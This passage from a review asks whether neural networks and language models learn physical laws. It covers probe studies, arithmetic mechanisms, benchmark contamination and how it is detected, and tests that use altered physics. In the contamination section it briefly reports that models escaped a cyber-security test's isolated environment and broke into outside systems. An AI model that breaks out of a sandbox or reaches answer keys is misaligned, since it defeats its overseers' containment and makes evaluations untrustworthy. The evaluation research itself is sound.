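| Last move | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Number of moves | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

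The paper calls the two measures R-IB, for respecting state, and D-IB, for distinguishing state. A network needs to do well on both, because a network that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect score on R-IB. In the last column, the best typical result is four out of eight, because random tasks give two positions the same answer half the time. The paper rescales both measures so that 1 is perfect.

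On a line with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, did much better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

The states of a solar system vary continuously, so the orbit version of the test compares distances between answers. It checks whether two cases that get similar answers from a learner given the true state also get similar answers from the network. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

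The researchers also tested networks trained only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often produced a board that had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

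A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something about the state. Pre-training the Othello transformer left its R-IB at about 0.7 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet it raised accuracy at a new task, judging which player had more discs, from 75% to 96%. That task depends entirely on the board, so the network must have learned something useful about the board in pre-training that the probe didn't detect.

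### How the coding of positions affected the result

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so the lists for two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

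Liu and colleagues tested how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues represented coordinates. They used a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a given quantity. The best weighted sums for the coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and the probe recovered points around a circle as four blurred clumps. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a network that can't represent distance accurately can't compute the force.

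In experiments with simple waves, the researchers found that the probe's error followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

This probably doesn't explain the whole failure. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have preserved them, perhaps in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Changing the coding also helps only partly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size and fine-tuned them on 25 true forces per orbit. They scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect). A plain network scored 0.34. The best one, which predicted each planet's movement relative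 to its star and had an extra training goal about changes over time, scored 0.54. Each network was trained only once.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up quickly over a long prediction, so the researchers added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to handle imperfect inputs. They also varied how many past positions a network received, then used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse.

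| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Prediction of future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

Two positions can be enough to predict a planet's next one. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it towards the star by the force times the square of the time step, which is 0.04. That puts it at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this pull, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

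Restricting the network to two positions supplies some physics, because it builds in the assumption that only the current position and velocity matter. The restriction also works only because every star in these simulations had the same mass. Two positions are enough to determine a planet's velocity, but determining how strongly its star pulls takes at least three. The stars in the original study ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

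### Why a curve-fitter can score higher

The network that encoded the ellipse predicted better than the one that encoded the force, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. Suppose each known position has a small random error of size s. The straight-line step doubles the latest position and subtracts the previous one, so its error is √(2² + 1²) × s, or about 2.2s, and later steps add to it. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the errors.

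A benchmark made of familiar orbits would therefore rank a model that fits curves above one that uses Newton's law. The curve-fitting model is also correct about these data, because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another and their orbits were exact Kepler ellipses. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. So a network could have learned the exact procedure that produced its training data without needing Newton's law.

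The ranking might reverse if the orbit changed partway through. If a spacecraft briefly fired its engine and the networks then saw two positions from its new orbit, the two-position network would have all it needs, while the other network would also see 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn the mechanism will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Both networks would probably fail with a star of twice the usual mass, since neither had trained on more than one mass.

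### What linear probes can show

Evaluators can't always find cases where a fitted curve and a law give different predictions, so evidence from inside a network would be useful. But a linear probe shows only that the network contains a piece of information, not that the network uses it.

Adding the next position to the previous one, subtracting twice the current one, and dividing by the square of the time step gives an estimate of the force. This estimate is a weighted sum of the three positions, so if the two-position network's internal numbers include its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can find the force among them however the network made the prediction. The lower R² in the 100-position network may mean only that it kept the previous position less precisely. To show that a network uses the force, researchers would have to change the internal numbers that encode it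 and see whether the prediction changes accordingly.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the part of the activations that encoded energy with the value from another pendulum state. The prediction hardly changed, and its changes had a correlation of −0.01 with the changes in energy. They got similar results for an orbiting body and for Poseidon-B, a pre-trained fluid model with 158 million parameters.

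This is good evidence that a successful probe doesn't prove a network uses the quantity the probe finds. It's weak evidence that the networks don't use the laws of motion, because a program that steps Newton's equations forward in time never calculates energy either. The network may also have stored the energy value in several places, in which case overwriting one copy would have little effect.

In an experiment more relevant to testing, Liao and Cao trained 12 networks on a task that could be solved using either the relevant quantity or a misleading clue. Probes read the quantity perfectly from all 12, but six failed when the clue stopped working. The overwriting test distinguished those six from the others.

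A probe can also miss what a network uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some internal numbers in the middle layers affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. The R² of 0.86 for the orbit network's coordinates therefore doesn't prove that the network lacked an accurate map. Results can also depend on how the probe is fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes on a small transformer picked out directions that the network didn't use, while probes with a penalty on large weights were mostly faithful to its computation.

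A quantity is only part of a law, even if a network uses it, because a law also specifies how things change. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) gave a controller an exact description of a cart balancing a pole and added noise to the rule that predicted the next state. The controller did worse as the noise increased, but the probes' R² stayed at 1.

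*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated orbits had internal frequencies inversely proportional to the size of the orbit raised to the power 1.4991, very close to the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. But a network needs the right orbital periods to predict positions well, so it could reproduce this relation without computing any force.

### How language models do arithmetic

Researchers have studied how language models do arithmetic in some detail, partly because they can check every answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including Llama3-8B, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped internal values between prompts to find which parts of the model affected the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

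Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to the remainder after division by some number, or to the size of one of the inputs. Each pattern allows many answers, but together they can single one out. For example, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and a third pattern could pick out 158.

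Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the sums that fitted it fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. They conclude that the models neither memorised the sums nor used a general algorithm. They also found the same kind of mechanism early in the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, so it hadn't replaced an earlier one. The finding applies to models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token and answer without written working. Models that process each digit as a separate token might work differently.

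Later studies complicate this account. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features in a model that work like entries in an addition table. One responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Another pathway estimates the size of the answer. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. The model is still combining partial rules, but fairly systematically.

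The rules also aren't tied to one way of writing a sum. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a sum in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the success to the failure. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The figure may overstate how much the formats share, because the copied activity came from layers where the answer was already readable and may have included some answers along with the method.

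Researchers still don't agree on how language models do arithmetic, as *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges. By the dependence standard, a collection of small rules that correctly computes every sum up to 1,000 follows the laws of arithmetic over that range. Knowing the mechanism helps evaluators predict where it will fail. Column addition works for numbers of any length, while rules tied to particular ranges may stop working beyond them.

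Reasoning models add another difficulty, because what a probe detects partway through their written working may have little to do with the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, as it worked through problems with several candidate answers. Researchers replaced the model's internal state just before it named one candidate with its state from just before it named another. The model then named the substituted candidate next with 70% probability, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

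### Do the results apply to large language models?

One objection is that results from a small orbit network may not apply to large language models. The network was trained only on positions, and nothing in its pre-training required it to compute a force. Large language models are trained on many statements of Newton's law and explanations of when it applies, and they can write a program that uses it. Size may also matter. Anthropic reports that its larger models share more of their internal circuitry between languages, which suggests that larger models may rely less on separate rules for separate cases.

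The objection is right that the orbit results can't tell us how often a language model answers a physics question without using the law. But they do show that a system can predict new cases almost perfectly and still fail to apply the governing law to a closely related task, and a counterexample like this doesn't require a large model. Better prediction may not always fix the problem, since in experiments by Liu and colleagues the more accurate network encoded the force less well.

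Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, which they labelled only as an "outcome". The model had to predict the outcome at the other positions. They repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

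Once a solver recognises the law, the task takes little calculation, because one labelled value is enough to predict all the others. In the paper's sample prompt, the star is at the origin, and the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The square of the planet's distance from the star is about 728 there and about 657 at the last position, so an inverse-square law gives a last outcome of 0.0000323.

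These models could have stated Newton's law if asked. They may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made errors while writing out 450 numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and much stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. Language-model agents can now infer unfamiliar force laws from experiments, although one described in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) found an altered law of gravitation but missed a second force. A better version of the test would let current models write code and tell them in half the trials that the outcome is a force. If a model succeeded only in those trials, its difficulty would be recognising when the law applies.

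## Contamination: when the training data already hold the answer

Before evaluators treat a language model's correct answer as evidence of reasoning, they have to check whether the answer was in its training data. Contamination takes several forms, and a precaution against one often doesn't protect against the others.

### How an answer can reach a model

Suppose an examiner reads a paper about a superconducting alloy and writes a question asking at what temperature a related alloy becomes superconducting. The table lists five ways information could reach a model and spoil the question. It follows a scheme that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) propose in *Benchmark Contamination*.

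| Form | What reaches the model | What can prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question and its answer, word for word, reworded or translated | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The paper that the examiner read | Questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | A later paper that reports the related alloy's temperature | Questions that nobody had answered by the training cut-off |
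| Distributional | Many similar questions that the same formula solves | Changing the question but not the physics, and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Cutting off network access and reading the record of the run |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. In an audit of 41 model reports and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found none that addressed all five forms. Two outside coders who applied the scheme often disagreed about when a category was relevant, so the boundaries are less clear than the table suggests.

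It is debatable whether the distributional form is contamination, since students also learn methods from similar problems. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Practice on superconductor problems undermines the claim that a model can work out an unfamiliar one from physical laws, but not the claim that it can solve standard ones.

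### How common it is and how much it matters

The best evidence on direct and distributional contamination comes from Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1% of its pre-training text and all of its post-training data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. Many MBPP tasks, such as flattening a nested list, are so elementary that any large body of code will include a solution, which makes the MBPP figure less alarming. The search also found that the reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions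 in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a leak the Olmo team has since fixed.

Contamination can raise scores even on questions that did not leak into the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples each. In one training set, 500 of the examples were reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR, which none of the examples duplicated, than models trained without the reworked questions.

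There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect. The researchers made four duplicates of each leaked question, matching the rate they estimated for MBPP, but they did this for 125 questions at once, so 5% of the training set resembled the benchmark. Some of the gain may also be real learning. In a separate experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%.

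Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of recall with 2,048 small programming tasks. In each task the model has to choose one of four values, and reasoning can't help because nothing in the task indicates which is right. Singh trained one version of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half, then compared the two versions on each task. Training on the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Accuracy was still only 28–36%, compared with 25% for guessing, although each answer had appeared 64 times in training. These results show that a model can train on an answer without reliably recalling it, but they don't measure the effect of full exposure, because Singh applied the extra training at less than half strength.

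Leaks through reinforcement learning may inflate benchmark scores less than leaks through worked solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model on worked answers to half the questions in six benchmarks, and its average score rose 8.8 points more than after clean training. When the questions leaked only in the reinforcement-learning stage, the average score was 0.8 points lower than after clean training for one model and 2.2 points higher for another. This is probably because reinforcement learning gives the model a mark for its own attempt but no solution to copy. However, these training runs were much shorter than commercial ones.

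A model with web access can also find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent called Tongyi Deep Research performed on six medical benchmarks. In MedMCQA, an older benchmark, it came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% of the questions where its searches had turned up only links to benchmark or exam sites. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, finding the answers added about 3 points to the overall score (a quarter of the questions times a 13-point advantage), which fits the paper's estimate that such leaks raise scores by up to 4%. Search as a whole raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate reading.

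Cutting off network access doesn't always work either. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models escaped the isolated environment of a cyber-security test and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

### Ways of detecting contamination

The simplest method is to search the training data for runs of text that also occur in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 characters. This finds copies but misses reworded versions. A training example about the period of "a bob on a 1 m string let go at π/6" poses the same problem as the earlier question about a one-metre pendulum released at 30 degrees, but the two share no long run of words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed. The best one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3%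 of the MBPP ones. Outsiders also can't use this method on most commercial models.

Likelihood tests need only the model. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a test question with a suspiciously high probability may have been in its training data. It is hard to decide what counts as suspicious, because some sentences get a high probability from any model. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on cases where they knew the right answer, and the methods got 201 of 335 right.

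The three methods failed for different reasons. The first compares the benchmark with similar texts the model has not seen, and it raised false alarms when the two differed in style. The second generates its own comparison texts, but it needs a benchmark of more than a few thousand questions to do this well. The third, CoDeC, puts one benchmark question before another and checks whether this helps the model predict the next one. It should help less if the model already knows the benchmark. CoDeC could not tell which part of a benchmark a model had trained on, which matters because developers often train on the part published for that purpose and report scores on the rest. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, a 2026 paper on Arabic texts, reports that small changes in wording can also change a verdict.

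Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. When Wang, Li and colleagues contaminated a model with worked answers, several likelihood tests at first ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning on clean questions then made every detection method less accurate, though the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than a clean one. When the researchers instead contaminated reasoning models as the final step of training, most tests did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident about unleaked questions from the same benchmark as well as the leaked ones, so the tests had little difference to detect.

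Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cut-off. If it does worse on the newer items, the older ones may have leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the result depends on how people write the questions. When they had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into multi-step problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cut-offs. When they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in the same fields, six models scored 0.7 to 5.3 points lower after the cut-off.

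Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that the lack of a drop in scores after the cut-off doesn't rule out contamination. Their results also suggest, more encouragingly, that having a paper in the training data may give a model little advantage on a problem that requires several steps from the paper's theorem. Neither reading is secure, because newer papers may yield easier problems, and the rise in scores after the cut-off suggests that they did.

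The last method, the canary string, depends on developers' cooperation. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included a document containing it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce one. This doesn't show that they were trained on the benchmark itself, since articles about benchmarks also contain the strings. Google has chosen to filter out the benchmark questions instead, and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is stricter because it also catches copies without the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary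 strings do nothing to stop a developer who wants the benchmark in the training data.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that all detection methods look for past contamination and can't guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean.

### Perturbation tests

The best-known early perturbation test is GSM-Symbolic (2024), which made new versions of 100 school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. Scores fell, by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. Many people took this as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

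*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found weaker evidence, with only eight showing a statistically significant drop in performance when the names and numbers were changed. The new versions also tended to contain larger whole numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. The causes of the remaining drops included weak arithmetic and losing track of which number belonged to which quantity. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

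In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reported that accuracy fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points when they changed the numbers in 100 physics problems. They attribute the drop to superficial pattern matching. But a model had to solve every variant of a problem (three in the released set) to get credit for the changed version, while it had to solve the original only once. Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode went from 75% to 53%. Suppose it could solve 89 of the 100 problems, with an 84% chance of success on each attempt, and that changing the numbers made no difference. It would then solve, on average, 0.84 × 89 ≈ 75 originals and 0.84³ × 89 ≈ 53 sets of three variants. Ordinary unreliability could therefore produce the whole drop. The researchers could have tested this by asking each original question three times and giving credit only if all three answers were right.

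Newer models mostly handle simple changes to a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Most changes of format and wording also had little effect on stronger models. New numbers or new wording also made little difference in the atmospheric problems of Ran and colleagues.

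*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of 684 short programs, first with the inputs from a public benchmark and then with ten changed inputs for each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 99% of the originals right. On the changed inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2's score fell by almost a fifth. Gemini's result shows that the changed versions were solvable, but some may have taken more steps to trace, so memorization isn't the only possible explanation for GPT-5.2's drop.

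### Subtracting the difficulty

A control model that cannot have seen the original questions, such as one trained only on texts that predate them, can help to separate memorization from difficulty. In an invented example, the tested model scores 85% on the original problems and 65% on versions with new numbers, while the control model scores 60% and 50%. Since the control could not have memorized the originals, its 10-point drop must come from harder arithmetic or some other change in difficulty. If the same change also lowered the tested model's score by 10 points, contamination would explain about 10 points of its 20-point drop.

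That assumption is important because the models differ in ability, and a change in difficulty may lower a strong model's score by fewer points than a weak one's. The table shows how the answer varies with the evaluator's assumptions.

| Assumed effect of the harder versions | Tested model's score on the originals without contamination | Points left for contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Both models lose the same number of points | 75% | 10 |
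| Both models lose the same share of their correct answers | 78% | 7 |
| Both models' errors grow by the same factor | 72% | 13 |

The choice matters less when the control model has similar ability. With 100 problems, the 10-point estimate could have a standard error as large as 9 points from chance alone, so an evaluator would need many more problems, or repeated attempts at each, to draw a firm conclusion.

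The calculation also assumes that contamination doesn't help with the changed versions, which is doubtful. In one of Singh's experiments, having seen the answer raised accuracy by 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 10.3 points on reworded ones. Comparing the two scores would therefore have put the effect of contamination at about a third of a point. When the structure of the task was changed more deeply, the advantage shrank to 5.6 points, so the same comparison would have shown about half of the effect. A small drop on reworded questions is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

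### Unpublished problems

A cleaner approach is to start with problems whose answers have never been published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Every answer is a number or set of numbers that would be hard to guess. Agents worked alone and without hints, once with web access and once without.

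GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on problems of this kind is about 89% to 99.9%. Without web access, it solved 46 of those 49 and no others. If web access made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that the same run would solve all three problems on which the two runs differed.

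On *Physics* (2025), a public set of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2%. On the unpublished problems, where the models had web access, they scored 98% and 54%. Contamination of the public set could explain why the weaker model scored so well on it. But the unpublished problems are also much harder and require long stretches of independent work, which could separate the two models even without contamination.

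Chandra and colleagues can't completely rule out leaks, because some of the specialists used AI tools while solving their own problems. The marking provides some reassurance. At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several more problems, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers were right. A model that had memorised a leaked solution would have repeated the error. (If the specialists rechecked only the disagreements, the score could only go up, since a model that made the same mistake as a specialist would keep its mark.)

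So it is very unlikely that GPT-6 Astra recalled the answers, though it may well have recalled the methods. Many contributors wrote their problems by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. They infer from the scores without web access that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a human expert would have to look up.

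One problem concerns the Page time, a turning point in how information escapes from a black hole. A published paper does the calculation in five dimensions, but the problem requires it in four. The solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem correctly, but two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as other models had used the standard method for the colliding balls.

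Problems like this already include a perturbation, because the published answer is wrong for the new case. By the dependence standard, GPT-6 Astra's success is good evidence that its answers change as the equations require. The evidence covers many areas of physics, but with only one new version of each calculation. Testing several more versions of each problem, with different dimensions or boundary conditions, would show how far the dependence extends.

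In most of the problems, the solver starts from a theory and works out a consequence. In the only problem that none of the five agents solved, the solver gets a curve and has to find a differential equation that would produce it, which is closer to discovering a law. But the intended solution also involves some wordplay on the question, so this one problem is weak evidence about whether the models are worse at finding laws than at using them.

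### Tests that draw on published papers

OpenAI's MedChemBench, announced in November 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its 99 problems come from 117 published papers and patents (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*). Each recreates a decision in early drug development. The model receives the target, candidate compounds and experimental results, and has to interpret them or choose the next step. It gets one attempt, without tools.

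Keeping the questions private wouldn't prevent contamination in this test, because the papers report what the chemists chose and what they measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't rule out prior exposure to the sources. A high score could therefore reflect reasoning about the evidence, memory of how the project turned out, or both.

GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit overall and 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures, but only 50.4% for ranking and selecting compounds and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties. A model could copy compound choices and measured values from a remembered paper, so if it had memorised most of the sources, it should have done better on those two tasks. Wholesale recall is therefore unlikely. But the two low scores may still include some remembered answers, in which case they overstate how well the model would make these judgements on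 a new project. OpenAI could test this by adding problems from projects still unpublished at the training cut-off and comparing the model's scores for these two tasks on the original and new problems.

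## Tests that change the laws of physics

Unpublished problems keep the answer out of the training data, but not the laws and methods used to reach it. Altering a law makes the test stricter, because a model that uses the familiar law will give the wrong answer.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) made the idea well known, although most of its tasks had nothing to do with physics. In one task, language models added numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. Only the point at which one carries changes, so a model that had learned addition as a general method should manage both bases. Models of the time often did better than guessing on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that a model had understood the changed rule.

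Evaluators have since applied the idea to physics in two ways. Some describe an unfamiliar world to a model, or show it examples, and check its predictions. Others hide the law in a simulator and leave the model to find it by experiment.

### What happens when the push stops

Suppose that force set an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so that F = mv replaced F = ma. Mass times speed doesn't have units of force, so the equation also needs a constant, which we can set to 1 per second. Someone pushes a 2 kg block along a frictionless surface with a force of 10 newtons for three seconds.

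| | F = ma | F = mv |
|---|---|---|
| Speed one second into the push | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Speed just before the push stops | 15 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Speed just after the push stops | 15 m/s | 0 |
| Distance covered ten seconds after the start | 127.5 m | 15 m |

Under F = mv, the block moves at 5 metres per second from the first instant. When the push stops, mv must equal zero, and because the block has mass, it halts at once. Nothing coasts, so a ball leaving a moving hand immediately loses its sideways motion and drops straight down. It falls at a steady 9.8 metres per second whatever its mass, because its weight is proportional to its mass and the mass cancels.

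The first row of the table would be useless as a test, since both laws give the same speed. The earlier example of a stone falling 20 metres would also be useless, since the fall takes about two seconds under either law. A fall from 80 metres, however, takes 4.0 seconds under F = ma and 8.2 seconds under F = mv.

Dong Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a world of this kind in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. The models never saw the equation. They read 12 everyday observations, such as that a block reaches full speed the instant a steady pull begins, and had to propose rules that explained them all. In fresh sessions, they rewrote the rules in usable form, made predictions about new situations and reviewed their own work. Each model made five attempts, and 6 of the 15 attempts passed.

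That pass rate understates how well the models handled the new law. In 14 of the 15 attempts the model passed the prediction stage, and none of the 45 numerical predictions had the ratio that F = ma would give. GPT-5.5 had the right rules and the right predictions all five times, but Zhang failed three of its attempts because the rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the rules four times, which Zhang attributes to the model reverting to F = ma, yet three of those four attempts still led to correct predictions. Some of these failures may be due to wording, because Zhang banned words such as "mass", "gravity" and "friction", and a model broke the ban even if it used a banned word only to say that the concept didn't apply.

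Zhang's second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. This theory appears often in models' training data, nearly always as a mistake. Again 6 of 15 attempts passed, but only 9 passed the prediction stage, so ordinary physics interfered more here. In one attempt, Claude predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum chamber, when it should have rejected the scenario because Aristotle's theory doesn't allow a vacuum. The marking was harsh in places. Claude once wrote that it would not quietly import the standard result that a feather falls just like a piece of iron, and Zhang counted the remark as a lapse into modern physics.

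### A world where everything decays

No attempt passed in Zhang's third world, where every directly measurable quantity, such as the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top or the radius of an orbit, loses 1% of its value each second. The models had to infer this rule from ten observations, including one of a spring whose swing shrank from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. In eight attempts they failed to state the rule properly, most often because they never said that the same rate applied to every quantity.

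Each attempt then included four numerical predictions, for a total of 60. Of these, 37 were correct and 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong size. In most of the wrong answers, the model had assumed that the energy decayed and calculated the swing from that. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy lost 1% a second, the swing would lose only about 0.5%. For a spring released at 20 cm, this world's rule gives a swing of 12.1 cm after 50 seconds, while the model's assumption gives 15.6 cm.

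This is the study's best evidence of ordinary physics displacing an unfamiliar rule. But the score of zero is less striking than it looks, because an attempt had to get every prediction right. If each number had an independent 62% chance of being correct, only about 2 attempts in 15 would get all four.

The rule also conflicts with the rest of ordinary mechanics, which Zhang leaves in place. The height a ball reaches is proportional to the square of its take-off speed, so if the speed falls by 1% a second, the height has to fall by about 2%, and the rule can't hold for both. It is sensible for a model to look for one underlying quantity and derive the others from it, even where it should have seen from the observations that the quantity isn't energy. Some of the 23 errors could come from this inconsistency in the rule.

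### Altered quantities and altered collisions

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) changes a quantity instead of a law. It tests models that take video as well as text. A model gets a short clip and one measurement, such as an object's size, and has to work out another, such as its speed. If a car is 4 metres long and travels its own length in 0.2 seconds, its speed is 20 metres per second. If the question gives the same car's length as 4 kilometres, the answer should be 20 kilometres per second.

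The researchers took 161 questions and multiplied the given measurement by ten different factors between 0.001 and 700. They also asked the original questions without the video. A model's score is its average success at ten levels of strictness, which range from allowing errors of up to 90% to allowing errors of up to 5%.

| Model | Original | Altered measurement | Original without the video |
|---|---|---|---|
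| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 29.9 | 46.1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 50.1 | 34.0 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 31.6 | 44.3 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 50.8 |

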